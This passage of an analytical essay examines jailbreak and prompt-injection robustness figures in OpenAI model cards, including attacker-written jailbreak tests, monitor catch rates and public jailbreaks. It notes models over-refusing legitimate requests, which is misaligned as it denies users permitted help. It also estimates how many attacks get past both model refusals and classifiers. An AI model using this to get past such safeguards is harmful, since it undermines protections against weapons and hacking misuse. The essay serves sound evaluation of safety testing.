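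A technique that Pliny had not published could easily be missing from that toolkit. FAR.AI also described its cost figures as optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's success within hours is compatible with FAR.AI's $14,000 figure because the institute employs experts who invent new attacks and had inside knowledge of OpenAI's safeguards.

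If Pliny's technique did get hacking help from Fable 5 despite its classifiers, Anthropic's 30 June statement that all reported jailbreaks of that model were minor would be out of date. The technique would not contradict any figure for GPT-5.6.

### GPT-6 Astra and attacks written by other models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level of its Preparedness Framework. In one test, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and had a working exploit for the official release after 41 hours of work without expert guidance. OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.6 was too weak to complete such an attack, and it could therefore no longer make that argument for Astra.

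OpenAI brought back a table of fixed jailbreak prompts for this model, with much harder prompts than in 2025. Other AI models, instructed to get past earlier GPT models, wrote the prompts. One of these attackers was GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained through self-play, a method in which a model improves by competing over many rounds. OpenAI considers GPT-Red especially strong at prompt injection.

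Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. This makes it harder for a model to score well just by recognising one attacker's style. The scores below are refusal rates. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models, to the card on 22 September.

| Attacks about | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
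|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI printed a 95% confidence interval beside each score, which it had not done in GPT-5's jailbreak table. For cybersecurity, the interval is 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra, so the gap is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have cybersecurity scores too close to rank. The width of the intervals suggests about 400 prompts per category.

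OpenAI did not report the two halves of the test separately, but the totals limit how much of Astra's gain could come from familiarity. Even if Astra refused every high-risk biology attack by familiar attackers, it must have refused at least 94.6% of those by the unfamiliar one to average 97.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 5.8%, so it cannot have refused more than 11.6% of the unfamiliar attacker's attempts. The improvement in biology therefore carried over to an attacker Astra had not trained against. For cybersecurity, the same arithmetic gives Astra at least 83% on the unfamiliar half but sets no useful limit for Sol.

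The comparison still favours Astra because the attackers wrote their prompts to defeat earlier models, and nobody optimised them against Astra. OpenAI acknowledged that the earlier models' low scores are partly a result of how it built the test. If OpenAI builds its next fixed set from attacks aimed at Astra, I expect Astra to score much lower on it, even if the model has not changed.

OpenAI tried to address this with a second test, in which attackers could react to Astra's answers over several turns. It kept these attackers out of training too, and described them as quite different from the ones it had trained against. It scored the test the same way as for GPT-5.6. OpenAI reported that Astra improved on earlier models but again published the results as a graph, with no values in the text. It also cautioned that some of GPT-6 Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests,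 including legitimate ones.

For prompt injection, OpenAI did publish an attack success rate together with the number of attempts allowed. Gray Swan tested Astra, with safeguards enabled, on 1,810 attacks that try to hijack an AI agent through material it reads. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own prompt injection test, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. The two tests used different attacks, so one figure can't be converted into the other, but part of the gap comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. If OpenAI had reported jailbreaks this way, readers could have compared a public jailbreak directly with the published figure.

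### One model, 98% and 59%

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a robustness figure depends on the attacks used. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported how well the model followed the cybersecurity policy on requests from real use and on invented ones. Two months later, in the Astra card, OpenAI reported the same model's results on the new jailbreak test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Where reported | Score |
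|---|---|---|
| Hacking requests, invented | GPT-5.6 card | 99.8% |
| Hacking requests from real use | GPT-5.6 card | 98.1% |
| Hacking jailbreaks written by attacker models | Astra card | 59.0% |
| Severe biology requests | both cards | 94.3% |
| Severe biology jailbreaks written by attacker models | Astra card | 10.3% |

On hacking, Sol failed about 2% of the time with requests from real use and 41% of the time with the attacks, roughly 20 times as often. On severe biology, the two scores in the same card differ by a factor of nine. All of these tests measured the model's own behaviour, so classifiers do not explain the gaps.

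OpenAI probably reported the same version of Sol in both cards, since its scores on the biology requests were identical in July and September. But Sol may have changed between the cards, because OpenAI warns that comparison scores can come from later versions.

These scores are compatible. The 98.1% is a fair guide to how Sol handles requests as people normally write them, and OpenAI never presented it as a jailbreak score. The 59% measures how Sol handles an attacker that has studied its predecessors. A jailbreak that got hacking help from Sol in July would have seemed to disprove the 98.1%, but it would have been unremarkable given the 59%, because two in five such attacks worked on the bare model.

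Readers did not have the lower figure in July because OpenAI published it eight weeks after Sol's general release, in a card where it made Astra look good. GPT-4o's first jailbreak scores likewise appeared when OpenAI wanted to promote o1-preview. A developer can have good reasons for the delay, such as having only just built the test, but people who rely on a model tend to learn its worst figures only when its replacement arrives. OpenAI could fix this by adding the new scores to the older model's card.

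### What the production safeguards add

OpenAI ran both jailbreak tests in the Astra card on the models alone, so the 41% of hacking attacks that got past Sol is not the failure rate of the finished product.

Sol and Astra have classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text and a separate check decides whether to block it. GPT-5's two-stage monitoring for biology now also covers hacking. In July, OpenAI reported that this monitoring caught 94.8% of a deliberately difficult set of biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases.

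If 41% of hacking jailbreaks get past Sol and the monitors miss 19.4% of those, about 8% get through both. For severe biology, the model alone lets through 89.7% of attacks, but the monitors would cut that to about 5%. These estimates assume that the monitors do as well on these jailbreaks as on OpenAI's test cases, but a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitors. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely.

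The monitors described in the cards do not cover violence, so the model's own refusals are probably most of the protection there. Sol refused only 21.6% of the attacks about moderate violence and 48.3% of those about severe violence. Davies described the same unevenness, which may explain why launch-day jailbreakers so often choose firebombs.

For Astra, OpenAI reported several tests of the whole system:

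- OpenAI replayed earlier jailbreaks and tried systematic variations of them. None produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks models to turn known browser flaws into working attacks.
- OpenAI's searches for new techniques did find further jailbreaks that obtained help with developing exploits. The company then added protections against them.
- Four private organisations looked for jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's policies without making the model much less capable. They found none that met the criteria.
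- SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, sent biology requests to the safeguarded system. Astra refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The private organisations' result of zero jailbreaks is hard to interpret because OpenAI did not state how many hours they spent or how many attempts they made. Anthropic did give a figure, 1,000 hours, with its claim about Fable 5. OpenAI's own testers, who could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found jailbreaks, so the zero does not mean that none existed.

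OpenAI did not list the earlier jailbreaks it replayed, so it is unclear whether Pliny's withheld technique was among them. The card's section on jailbreak testing also does not mention the UK AI Security Institute, which had broken GPT-5.6 in every round. A new attempt by the institute on the final system would have been the most informative test of whether Astra's safeguards were better.

Astra's 82.9% in SecureBio's test is well below the 99.8% it scored on OpenAI's severe biology requests, even though SecureBio tested the model with its safeguards. The two organisations probably disagree about which requests a model should refuse, and SecureBio had noted that the answers Sol did give varied in risk. Astra's stricter behaviour also blocked more harmless requests. It allowed 95.3% of SecureBio's, down from 99% for Sol. OpenAI's own test found a smaller drop, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

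### Public attacks in the first days

No news outlet or security firm appears to have documented a jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra in its first days. As with Gemini 4 Argon, someone may still have managed one.

Few people could try to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra at first. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave it to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, which supports defensive security work. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get it "in the coming days." Pliny had broken GPT-4o within hours, partly because anyone could use it in ChatGPT.

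A screenshot of Astra writing exploit code would also be hard to judge, because the same answer could be a serious jailbreak on one account and normal service on another. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of them with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders.

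OpenAI also makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. A well-known jailbreaker might therefore face a stricter model than an ordinary user, and a prompt that fails for the jailbreaker could work for the ordinary user. Reports of Astra jailbreaks would need to state the type of account used.
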